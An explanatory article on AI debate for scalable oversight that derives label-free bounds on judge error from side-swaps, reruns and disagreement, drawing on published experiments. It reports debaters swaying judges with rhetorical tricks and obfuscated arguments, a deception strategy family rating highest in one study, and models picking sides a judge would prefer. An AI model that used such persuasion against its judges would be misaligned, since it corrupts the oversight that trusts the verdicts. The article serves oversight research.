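# Side-swapping, reruns and judge agreement as signs that AI debate has failed

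## What is AI debate, and why look for its failures without knowing the right answers?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

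AI debate is meant to address a weakness in training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a flaw is too subtle for the rater to notice, a second system with the same abilities might point it out, and if that objection is flawed, the first system can point that out in turn. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of giving accurate feedback to systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

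### The 2018 game

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each agent plays only to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a traveller who asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate ends when the losing side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow one line of objections,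 and doesn't have to think of passports unprompted or weigh beaches against glaciers.

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, so a model trained to win should become more honest. They treat the claim as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting.

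There is also a theoretical argument, and one of its examples shows how a debate is supposed to expose a false claim. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one of the halves is false too. Bob names that half. Alice then has to split it and defend the new counts, Bob again names the false one, and so on until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge can then settle the dispute with a few additions and one primality test, even though nobody could count all the primes.

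A judge restricted to polynomial time (roughly, to computations that stay feasible as the question grows) can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The same judge inspecting answers directly can handle only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. But the debate result assumes perfect play, which requires Bob to know every time which half contains the lie.

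Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Their judge, a simple image classifier, received only six pixels of each image and identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

### Verdicts as rewards

Irving and colleagues propose debate as a way to train models through self-play, in which copies of one model argue against each other and the judge's verdict serves as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method with an AI judge that votes eight times on every exchange. A debater that gets six of the eight votes receives a reward of 0.75 and its opponent receives 0.25.

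After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer directly. The judge's mistakes during training still affect the answers it gives then. If the judge wrongly decides that the traveller should go to Alaska, for example, training rewards a model for arguing something false.

### Who argues for what, and when

In the 2018 proposal, each agent picks its own answer, so neither has to lie, and Alice and Bob may both say Bali. Many later experimenters assigned the sides instead, to see how judges cope when one debater must defend the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were humans, most of them from New York University's debate team, who argued about short stories that the judge could not read.

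The same researchers introduced consultancy, the method usually compared with debate. One expert argues for a randomly chosen answer, and nobody argues against it. They designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge hears a single persuasive source that is wrong half the time. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

Forcing a model to defend an answer it would never have given is a little artificial. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore compared assigned and open versions of both debate and consultancy, on nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, logic and images. In an assigned debate, Alice has to argue for Alaska even if the model behind Alice would have said Bali. In an open debate, one debater (the protagonist) argues for the answer the model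 gives when asked directly, and the other argues for the opposite answer. In open consultancy, a single consultant argues for the model's own answer, with no opponent. For the open versions, they reused the assigned debates and picked out which debater's side matched the model's own answer.

The model's own answer was right on 88% of questions that came with a source text to quote, 84% of text-only questions without a source text, and 71% of questions with images. The questions it got wrong are the ones that matter for training. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

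Another format has no list of two answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses proposer-critic debates, in which a proposer works out its own answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. For example, the proposer might say Bali and the critic might agree. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues has the same two roles, and its critic wins by persuading the judge that the answer is wrong.

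This difference affects what can be checked afterwards. When the debaters are assigned sides, it is easy to do a side-swap, which means running the question again with the answers exchanged, so that Alice argues for Bali and Bob for Alaska. There may be no opposing side to swap if the critic is free to agree.

Debates also differ in when each side speaks. In simultaneous debate, both sides write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's. In sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous speeches because earlier work had found that speaking second can sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats in their experiments.

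Side-swapping is easy to confuse with reversing the order of the speeches. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They showed each debate to their AI judges twice, the second time with the debaters in reverse order but the arguments unchanged, because such judges tend to favour a particular position on the page. Separately, to measure how often one debater beats another, they used a side-swap: they exchanged the answers the two had to defend and averaged the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. A side-swap doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

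Their study used both cross-play and self-play. To rank 20 debaters, built from four language models, they ran a cross-play tournament, in which no debater ever met itself and one side may be better at arguing. To measure how accurate the judges were, they used self-play debates between copies of the same model, where the two sides are evenly matched.

### Where the answers run out

If correct answers were available, a developer would train on them directly and would not need a judge. Kenton and colleagues make this point in their 2026 training study and list tasks that lack such answers: summarising very long documents or everything a coding agent has done, open-ended research, and trade-offs between competing values. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider AI research tasks that would take a person between 5 and 15 days. The traveller's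 question is a smaller example, because nobody can take both trips in the same fortnight and compare them.

Researchers measure judges on questions whose correct answers, the ground truth, they already have, and hope that the result carries over to questions without known answers. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the benefit of debate varies a great deal even among questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues found that when the debaters could read a story and the human judges could not, the judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% without help. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, weak AI judges that had the same material as the debaters gained little or nothing over answering alone.

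The results also depend on the judge. Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics, with about half of them led to start with a false belief, and debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Elasky and colleagues saw gains in three of their five pairings of debater and judge, all on programming and logic puzzles. They call it a hypothesis that these gains would transfer to fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

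Results vary so much from one labelled test to the next that a developer can learn rather little about research planning from an accuracy figure for mathematics or reading comprehension. Buhl and colleagues list the same worry among the objections to their own argument. There is probably also a selection effect. A question has a known answer because somebody found a way to settle it, and judges are likely to follow the arguments best on questions that people can settle.

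### Two verdicts that cannot both be right

Ideally, we would measure the error rate, the share of verdicts that pick a wrong answer, but that requires ground truth. Without it, we can still compare verdicts with one another. Suppose exactly one of Alaska and Bali is right for this traveller. If a judge picks Alaska on Monday and Bali on Tuesday, we know that one of those verdicts is wrong, even if we don't know which.

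Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, applied this kind of reasoning to the debaters. They staged 60 debates between different AI models on policy questions and privately asked each model how likely it was to win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Only one side can win, so they could tell without a judge or an answer key that at least one model in each of those debates was overconfident.

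There are three signals of this type for the judge's own mistakes. A two-sided win occurs when Alice wins the question arguing for Alaska, then wins it again arguing for Bali after a side-swap. A flip occurs when the verdict changes in a rerun with the same assignments, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which this happens. Judge disagreement occurs when two judges read the same debate and choose different answers. Each signal involves two contradictory verdicts, one for Alaska and one for Bali, so at least one of them is wrong.

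Irving and colleagues already proposed some related methods in their 2018 paper. They suggested asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements, since a judge who is still changing sides at the end has not reached a settled view. They also suggested playing each question twice, so that each agent speaks first once, and taking a majority vote among several judges.

None of the three signals can detect a stable error, meaning a wrong verdict that stays the same in every run, under every assignment of sides and from every judge. Suppose Bali is the right answer, but every available judge firmly believes that passports take months and discounts whatever a debater says about expedited service. Alaska then wins every time, and the verdicts are all consistent but wrong. Contradictions between verdicts can therefore show that the error rate is at least a certain amount, but finding none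 doesn't limit how high it could be.

This would matter less if judges mostly erred at random, because Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. But there is now direct evidence that human judges also make systematic errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates one side, which could be right or wrong, used a rhetorical trick such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to manipulation selected to work. Such tricks can support any answer, so a debater who relies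 on them may well produce two-sided wins, whereas a false belief about passports helps only the debater arguing for Alaska.

Stable errors can come from obfuscated arguments as well as from judges' beliefs. Barnes and Christiano described these in *Debate update* (2020) as long arguments for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate. In the formal version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks a problem into parts and answers all but one correctly, and finding the wrong answer would take more computation than either debater can manage. In the prime-counting debate, Bob would know that Alice's total is wrong but not which half contains the error.

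## What does it show if a debater wins whichever answer it is given?

When a debater wins with both answers, one of the two verdicts is wrong. Counting these cases therefore gives a minimum for the judge's error rate without an answer key.

Suppose debaters X and Y are given two answers, Alaska and Bali, and exactly one is right. X argues for Alaska in the first run and Bali in the second, and Y argues for the other answer each time. The two verdicts can combine in four ways.

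| Verdict when X argues for Alaska | Verdict when X argues for Bali | Winner of both runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Bali | X | exactly one |
| Bali | Alaska | Y | exactly one |
| Alaska | Alaska | Alaska | none or both |
| Bali | Bali | Bali | none or both |

Let S be the share of questions with a two-sided win, by either debater. Half of the verdicts on those questions are wrong, which adds S/2 to the error rate. Let U be the share of questions on which the wrong answer won both runs. Then:

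error rate = S/2 + U

We can observe S but not U, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1 − S. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from S/2 to 1 − S/2.

Suppose a developer runs 200 questions both ways and collects 400 verdicts. X wins both ways on 50 questions, Y wins both ways on 10, and the same answer wins both times on the remaining 140. That makes 60 questions with a two-sided win, so S is 30%. One verdict on each of those questions is certainly wrong, so the error rate is at least 60 out of 400, or 15%. But if the judge was also wrong both times on the other 140 questions, there are 280 more mistakes, and the error rate is 85%.

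Few people would expect a judge to be that bad, but ruling it out requires an outside assumption. If the developer assumes that the judge is right at least half the time on the 140 consistent questions, the maximum drops to 50%, which is still far above 15%.

The floor applies to the two runs combined. All 60 mistakes could have fallen in the second run, in which case a developer who stopped after the first would have avoided them. But if a coin toss decides which assignment comes first, we should expect about 30 mistakes in each run. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the floor for that set is probably between 12% and 18%, allowing for sampling error.

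Throwing out the 60 contradictory questions removes 60 mistakes, but the judge could still be wrong about any number of the other 140.

A two-sided win also doesn't prove that the winner is unusually persuasive. A judge who tossed a coin for every verdict would produce two-sided wins on about half of the questions, split about evenly between X and Y. In the example, the evidence that X has an advantage is that it has 50 two-sided wins to Y's 10.

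### Working from win rates

Researchers usually publish each debater's overall win rate, not the results on each question. The overall rate still gives a floor, but a weaker one. When the same answer wins both runs, X and Y win once each, so only two-sided wins can move a debater's win rate away from 50%. In the example, X gets 100 verdicts from its two-sided wins and 140 from the consistent questions, for a total of 240 out of 400, or 60%.

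The error rate must be at least the distance between the average win rate and 50%, which here is 10 percentage points. This minimum is lower than the 15% we got from the individual questions because Y's ten two-sided wins cancel out ten of X's in the average, even though the judge made a mistake on all twenty of those questions.

When both debaters win 50% of the time, the floor from the win rate is zero, however bad the judge is. A judge who always picks the answer that comes first alphabetically never lets a debater win with both answers, but is wrong about half the time if the right answer is equally likely to come first or second.

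### A consultant the judge nearly always believes

A similar calculation works for consultancy. Suppose the consultant argues for both answers to 100 questions, in 200 separate sessions, and the judge believes it in 180 of them. The consultant argues for the right answer in only 100 sessions, so the judge must believe it in at least 80 sessions where it argues for the wrong one. At most 120 of the 200 verdicts can be right.

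In general, let c be how often the judge believes the consultant when it's right, and w how often when it's wrong. The consultant's average win rate W is (c + w)/2. The judge is correct on believing a right consultant or rejecting a wrong one, so the accuracy is (c + 1 − w)/2. Substituting w = 2W − c gives:

accuracy = c + 0.5 − W

Since c can't exceed 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 − W. This is the useful limit when W is at least one half. Below that, the judge rejects too many right consultants to reach it, and the limit becomes 0.5 + W. The debate floor is the same result with X in place of the consultant.

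In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on the first consultancy experiments, complained that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues in 2024 had believed the consultant "like, 90 percent of the time". Taking that rough figure at face value, W in this formula is 0.9 and the judge's accuracy can't have been above 60%. It can't have been below 40% either, because the judge rejected the consultant only about 10% of the time and so can't have rejected many right answers. Khan and colleagues used an answer key to measure the accuracy, which was 54%.

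The win rate also helps explain a poor score. In their 2026 experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics, Carro and colleagues found that human judges were right 51.25% of the time before consultancy and 48.75% afterwards. A judge who believes every consultant would score about 50%, and so would a judge who ignores the consultant and guesses. The win rate would be close to 100% for the first judge and close to 50% for the second, so a developer could tell them apart without an answer key.

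All this depends on the consultant arguing for each answer equally often. The bound doesn't hold in open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway. If the consultant is right on 84% of questions, a judge who always believes it will also be right on 84%, with a W of 100%.

### The 2024 tournament

Khan and colleagues made swapped win rates a standard way to measure debaters. They wanted a measure of progress that they could compute without knowing the correct answers, and then tested it on questions with known answers.

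The models are now several generations old. The debaters, most of them versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (very roughly 5,000 words) that the judge could not read. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote three rounds of short speeches, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

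To get more persuasive versions of the same model, the researchers had it generate up to 32 candidate speeches and kept the one GPT-4-Turbo rated most convincing without access to the story. They also had a critic suggest improvements. Neither method used the correct answers.

They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. If X's rating is d points above Y's, the formula predicts that X will win with probability:

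1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins about 76%. A debater's overall rating comes from matches where it defended both answers to each question, so the rating measures how good it is at winning regardless of side.

Using the answer key, the researchers also gave each debater two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In debates between copies of the same model on new questions, the judge was more accurate when the model had a higher rating.

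With the strongest debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, compared with 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. By the bound above, the human judges can't have believed their consultants more than 72% of the time, so they were much more sceptical than the AI judge Michael described.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend, with more persuasive consultants making the judge less accurate. This is partly arithmetic, because a consultant that always wins leaves the judge with an accuracy of exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues used that point when they fitted a line to their results. Debates between copies of one model don't have this problem, because the model can't beat itself more than half the time on average, however persuasive it becomes. Michael raised the judge's gullibility as a weakness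 of the comparison. His group later trained a better-calibrated judge, in work led by Samuel Arnesen, and debate was still the only method they tested in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate.

In the tournament's most one-sided match, a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its speeches after criticism beat a basic GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of verdicts, averaged over both assignments, so at least 36.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In a match between two of the strongest versions of GPT-4-Turbo, with the same judge, the winner took 50.5%, which gives a floor of 0.5%. The real error rate can be far above that floor. When one of those two versions debated a copy of itself on other questions, the judge was wrong about 24% of the time.

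A high floor doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad either. Khan and colleagues had two other models judge the same transcripts. In the one-sided match, Claude 2.1 gave the winner 78.7% of verdicts and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it 70.5%, for floors of 28.7% and 20.5%. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest floor of the three, yet it was the most accurate judge when the debaters were evenly matched. It was better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which made it more likely to err when the weak debater was right. A developer who chose the judge with the lowest floor would have picked GPT-3.5-Turbo, the worst of the three.

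A debater that wins from both sides may have an opponent that is poor at defending the truth, so its wins don't necessarily show that it manipulated anyone. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that the debater with the right answer had chosen its evidence badly in 67% of them. Often it left out a quotation from the story that would have settled the matter. A stronger debater on the correct side might have helped more than a more careful judge.

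The researchers also found that models trained to be honest would sometimes concede when told to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge look more accurate than it was. This is one reason Khan and colleagues recommend using Elo rating rather than judge accuracy to improve debaters. A debater that concedes half its debates will have a poor rating, even if the judge is right every time. Concessions can also prevent a side-swap from revealing mistakes. If both debaters wrongly believe that Bali is a bad choice and concede whenever they have to defend it, Alaska wins both runs.

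Ratings from AI judges only partly predicted how persuasive debaters were to people. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters on human judges, one rated 79 and the other −60, and the two performed very similarly. Both were clearly less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo, even though its rating of 141 was much closer to 79 than 79 was to −60.

Later work gives some support to the link between persuasiveness and accuracy on the same kind of story questions. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, wrote prompts describing 35 debating strategies and sorted them into families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. They ran a tournament, dropped the lower-rated half of most families, had a model write variations on the rest, and repeated this for 20 generations. In one run with a small, 7-billion-parameter model, the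 correlation between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on held-out questions was 0.892 (1 is perfect).

I would be cautious with that number if it were the only evidence, since it rests on ten questions.

The pool also included a family of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept inept. Including them would strengthen the correlation even if the competent strategies hardly differed. In a larger run with 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the tournament, but the deception family had the highest average rating by the end.

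### Mathematics problems

In the story experiments, the debaters had read the story but the judge hadn't. Khan and colleagues also tried debate without that advantage, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse with debate than when it answered alone.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues looked at this case more closely in 2024, using debaters that reasoned better than the judge but had no extra information. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judge more accurate. A small replication on grade-school mathematics problems had the same result, with no positive relationship between a debater's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy. Its researchers took 100 problems and generated a wrong answer to each, with a false proof. Seven models debated each other in a single round of speeches, and four models judged. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy,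 and it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

The rankings seem to have reflected the judges' preferences more than the debaters' mathematical ability. GPT-4o was one of the stronger models in the group, but the Llama 2 judge ranked it last of the seven, and GPT-4o ranked itself fifth when it was the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself.

A debater's overall rating is roughly the average of how persuasive it is when right and how persuasive it is when wrong, while the judge's accuracy in self-play depends on the gap between the two. A model can raise its average by getting better at defending right answers, wrong answers or both, but the gap grows only if it improves more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In the story experiments, the average and the gap happened to rise together. On mathematics problems, concessions may have helped to separate the average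 from the gap, since a model that admits its proof is wrong loses rating points but makes the judge more accurate.

Elasky and colleagues have since found a better predictor for tasks of this kind. On programming and logic puzzles, debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judge also did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Measuring whether the critic is better than the judge requires labelled questions, so this predictor can't replace a label-free measure.

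### Answers that can both be right

So far we have assumed that exactly one of the two answers is right. The floor only requires that they aren't both right. If Alaska and Bali are both terrible choices for this traveller, every verdict is wrong, so the floor still holds, though the upper limit doesn't. But if the traveller would be happy in either place, X can win both runs without the judge making a mistake.

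Open-ended tasks often have this problem, because two research plans can both be sound and two summaries of a document can both be accurate. The developer can avoid it by having the debaters argue about a single piece of work. X argues that a plan contains a serious error and Y argues that it doesn't, and then they swap. These claims can't both be true, as long as the judge means the same thing by "serious error" in both runs.

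The plan also has to stay the same when the debaters swap roles. In many proposer-critic debates, the proposer writes its own answer, so swapping roles produces a new one. If Y successfully attacks X's plan, and X then successfully attacks Y's, both plans may be bad. Similarly, a critic winning almost every debate after training proves the judge mistaken only if we know that some of the answers the critic attacked were right. In his talk, Michael also listed the choice between two wrong answers as an underexplored problem for training, because either verdict rewards a false answer.

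Some questions may have no right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 questions of this type. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models debated each other in every pairing, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

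In the simultaneous debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge gave 24 verdicts per question. On average, 84.5% of them went to the same side. If the questions had right answers, at least 15.5% of the verdicts would be wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same question can't both be right. If they don't have right answers, the 15.5% still measures how often the judge departed from its usual verdict, but it isn't an error rate.

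Most of that inconsistency could be due to unequal debaters. OpenAI's o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. In the other three pairings, the stronger model won between 56% and 63% of the time. On average, the win rates in the six pairings were about 14 percentage points from 50%. By the same reasoning as before, those win rates alone require about 14% of the verdicts to go against the judge's usual side, so little of the inconsistency is left to attribute to other causes.

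### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model for its view several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. They then gave each model two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it defended its own view and one for debates in which it argued against that view. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view.

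The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debaters in training can have beliefs without an answer key, so if sincerity made them more persuasive, debate would have a useful bias towards honesty even on questions that nobody can check. But the bias would only be towards what the models believe, which can be wrong.

Another explanation seems at least as likely. The judge is also a language model, and it may have agreed with the debaters from the start. Many of the dilemmas were fairly one-sided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and the verdicts mostly favoured the same side no matter who argued for it. If so, a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

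In a second test in the same study, the researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, a sincere one for that model's own view and an insincere one against it, and asked which was better on several criteria. GPT-5 found the insincere arguments clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. If the sincere arguments weren't better by these measures, their success in the debates may well have come from the judge's sympathies.

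In another part of the study, the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the model, then let the model choose its side. The models often abandoned their own view and chose the side the judge was likely to prefer. They rarely did this without a description of the judge. When debaters pick their own sides, the choice may therefore reflect what they think will win, so a developer running a side-swap should assign the sides.

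### Identical debaters and speaking order

In self-play, X and Y are copies of the same model, so neither is the better debater. If X wins with both answers, the reason must be something about its role, its place in the speaking order, or chance. The contradictory verdicts still count towards the floor.

This limits what a developer can learn from self-play. Suppose a model has learned a trick that sways the judge in favour of any answer. Its opponent is a copy that has learned the same trick, so each wins about half the time and nothing looks unusual. To notice the trick, the developer would have to run the model against a different one, such as a version from before it learned the trick.

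Speaking order seems to matter. Besides the simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues ran sequential ones, in which the second speaker had the last word. Each pairing produced 290 debates, so the second speaker would be expected to win about 145 if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pairing with the largest gap in ability.

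The sequential debates didn't always swap the sides, though. In the first debate, one model chose its side and spoke first, and its opponent took the other side. In the second, the opponent chose and spoke first. If both models preferred the same side, they swapped answers between debates. But if they preferred opposite sides, each defended the same answer in both debates, and only the speaking order changed. A debater that won both of those debates had won twice with the same answer, so its wins didn't contradict each other.

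In their 2026 study of detective stories, Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their human judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the debates without rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%. Going by these numbers, speaking first was an advantage.

If the two groups of judges were about the same size, the first speaker won roughly 61% of the verdicts, so at least about 11% of the verdicts were wrong. The actual error rate, measured against the answer key, was about 48%. Someone who had only the win rates could not have detected most of the mistakes in this experiment.

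Speaking order may not have caused the difference. There were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke second may simply have been harder to solve. To find out, the researchers would have to generate new debates about each story with the speakers in the opposite order. Rearranging the existing transcripts would test how the judge reads, but it wouldn't be enough here because the second speaker's arguments were written as replies to the first.

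## What do verdicts that change between reruns reveal?

Besides swapping sides, a developer can rerun the debate with Alice still arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. If the verdict flips, one of the two verdicts is wrong, as with a two-sided win. What else we learn depends on which part of the debate the developer repeated.

### Three ways to run a debate again

The simplest rerun gives the same transcript to the same judge a second time. A language model picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so it can read the same transcript twice and choose Alaska once and Bali once. Nothing else has changed, so any change in the verdict comes from the judge's sampling. This doesn't work well with a human judge, who will remember the first verdict.

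A developer can also show the judge the same arguments with the debaters in the opposite order, as Khan and colleagues did in 2024 and Carro and colleagues did in 2026. If the verdict flips, the judge is sensitive to the order of the arguments. This sensitivity differs from ordinary randomness, because a judge that always picks the first debater gives the same verdict every time it rereads a transcript and changes it every time the order is reversed.

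The rerun that takes the most compute is a new debate, in which both models write their speeches again. Bob might mention the expedited passport in one debate and leave it out of the next. A changed verdict can therefore reflect chance differences in the arguments as well as in the judge's sampling.

Rerunning only the judge can miss most of the instability in a debate's verdict. Suppose the judge picks Bali 90% of the time when Bob mentions the expedited passport and 10% of the time otherwise, and Bob mentions it in half of all debates. If the judge reads the same transcript twice, its two verdicts differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). But across new debates Alaska and Bali each win half the time, so the verdicts of two debates differ 50% of the time.

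*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly separates a judge's random instability from its preference for the first position. It also considers sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The developer has to keep both fixed between runs to know what caused a verdict to change.

### What a flip rate of 20% implies

Suppose a developer runs every debate twice and the verdict changes on 20% of the questions. The developer's assumptions determine what this implies about the error rate.

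| Assumption | Error rate if 20% of questions flip |
|---|---|
| Exactly one answer to each question is right | at least 10% |
| Also, the runs are independent | at least 11.3% |
| Also, most runs would be right on every question | between 11.3% and 20% |
| Runs are independent and the split between them is calibrated | 20% |

The 10% comes from the same counting as in a side-swap. If D is the flip rate, the error rate is between D/2 and 1 − D/2, which here means between 10% and 90%.

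Independence means that once we know the question, the first verdict doesn't help to predict the second. New debates between the same models with the same settings should meet this condition. Suppose the judge has the same chance e of making a mistake on every question. Two runs differ when one is wrong and the other is right, so:

D = 2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% would give a flip rate of only 18%, because on 1% of the questions both runs are wrong and the mistake doesn't show. If some questions are harder than others, the flip rate is lower still. A judge that makes no mistakes on half of the questions and errs 20% of the time on the rest has the same average error rate of 10%, but a flip rate of 16%. So 2e(1 − e) is the highest flip rate we should expect from an error rate of e. Solving for e gives:

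error rate ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

With D at 20%, that is about 11.3%. (The same equation gives an upper limit of 88.7%.)

Some cases are probably harder to judge than others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often changes to the input flipped the verdicts of language-model judges and of an alternative called typed decision models. Both kinds of judge tended to flip on the same prompts, and the prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in flips. If flips between ordinary reruns also depend on the prompt, the true error rate will be above 11.3% even without any stable errors.

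The 20% upper limit requires a much stronger assumption, that on every question the judge would be right in at least half of many reruns. The chance p of a mistake on a question is then at most one half, so the chance of a flip, 2p(1 − p), is at least p. Averaged over all questions, the error rate therefore can't exceed the flip rate D. But this assumption rules out stable errors, and the developer wanted to find out whether there were any. A developer with good grounds for this assumption could rerun every debate many times, take the majority verdict, and have almost no errors left to estimate.

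More runs also raise the lower bound on the error rate. If ten debates on one question split seven to three, at least three of the verdicts are wrong, and averaging this minority share over all the questions gives the lower bound. With a flip rate of 20% and many independent runs, it will be between 11.3% and 20%. It reaches 20% when the judge is equally likely to choose either answer on 40% of the questions and never changes its verdict on the others.

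Unlike a rerun, reversing the order of the debaters is a deliberate change by the developer, so the two runs are no longer independent. Independent runs can flip on at most half of the questions on average, but a judge that always picks the first debater flips on all of them when the order is reversed. Only the D/2 floor applies to order reversal.

Even so, deliberately reversing the order reveals more than leaving it to chance. Suppose the order decides the verdict on 40% of transcripts. If the developer shows every transcript in both orders, the verdict flips on 40% of the questions and the floor is 20%. If the developer tosses a coin for the order each time, the two runs use different orders only half the time, so the flip rate is 20% and the floor from the independence formula drops to 11.3%.

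### Can the flip rate equal the error rate?

A result in machine learning seems to offer an estimate of the error rate, which is more useful than a floor. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same photographs, varying only random details such as the starting weights, and then compared their labels on new photographs. The two networks disagreed at a rate close to their error rate. The disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero, if both networks made identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never made a mistake on the same image.

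In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, networks with different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of the test images and mislabelled 33.7%. When trained on different photographs, the networks disagreed on 35.4% and mislabelled 34.1%.

Earlier work by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal found that many images had more disagreement than error and many had less, and that the differences cancelled out in the total. This ruled out the simple explanation that every image is either easy, so that all networks get it right, or so hard that they guess, because disagreement and error would then match on each image.

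Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. In a debate, this would mean that the share of reruns favouring an answer equals the chance that the answer is right. Take all the questions on which 80% of reruns favour one answer. If the judge is calibrated, that answer is right on 80% of these questions and wrong on the other 20%. A single run is then wrong with probability:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

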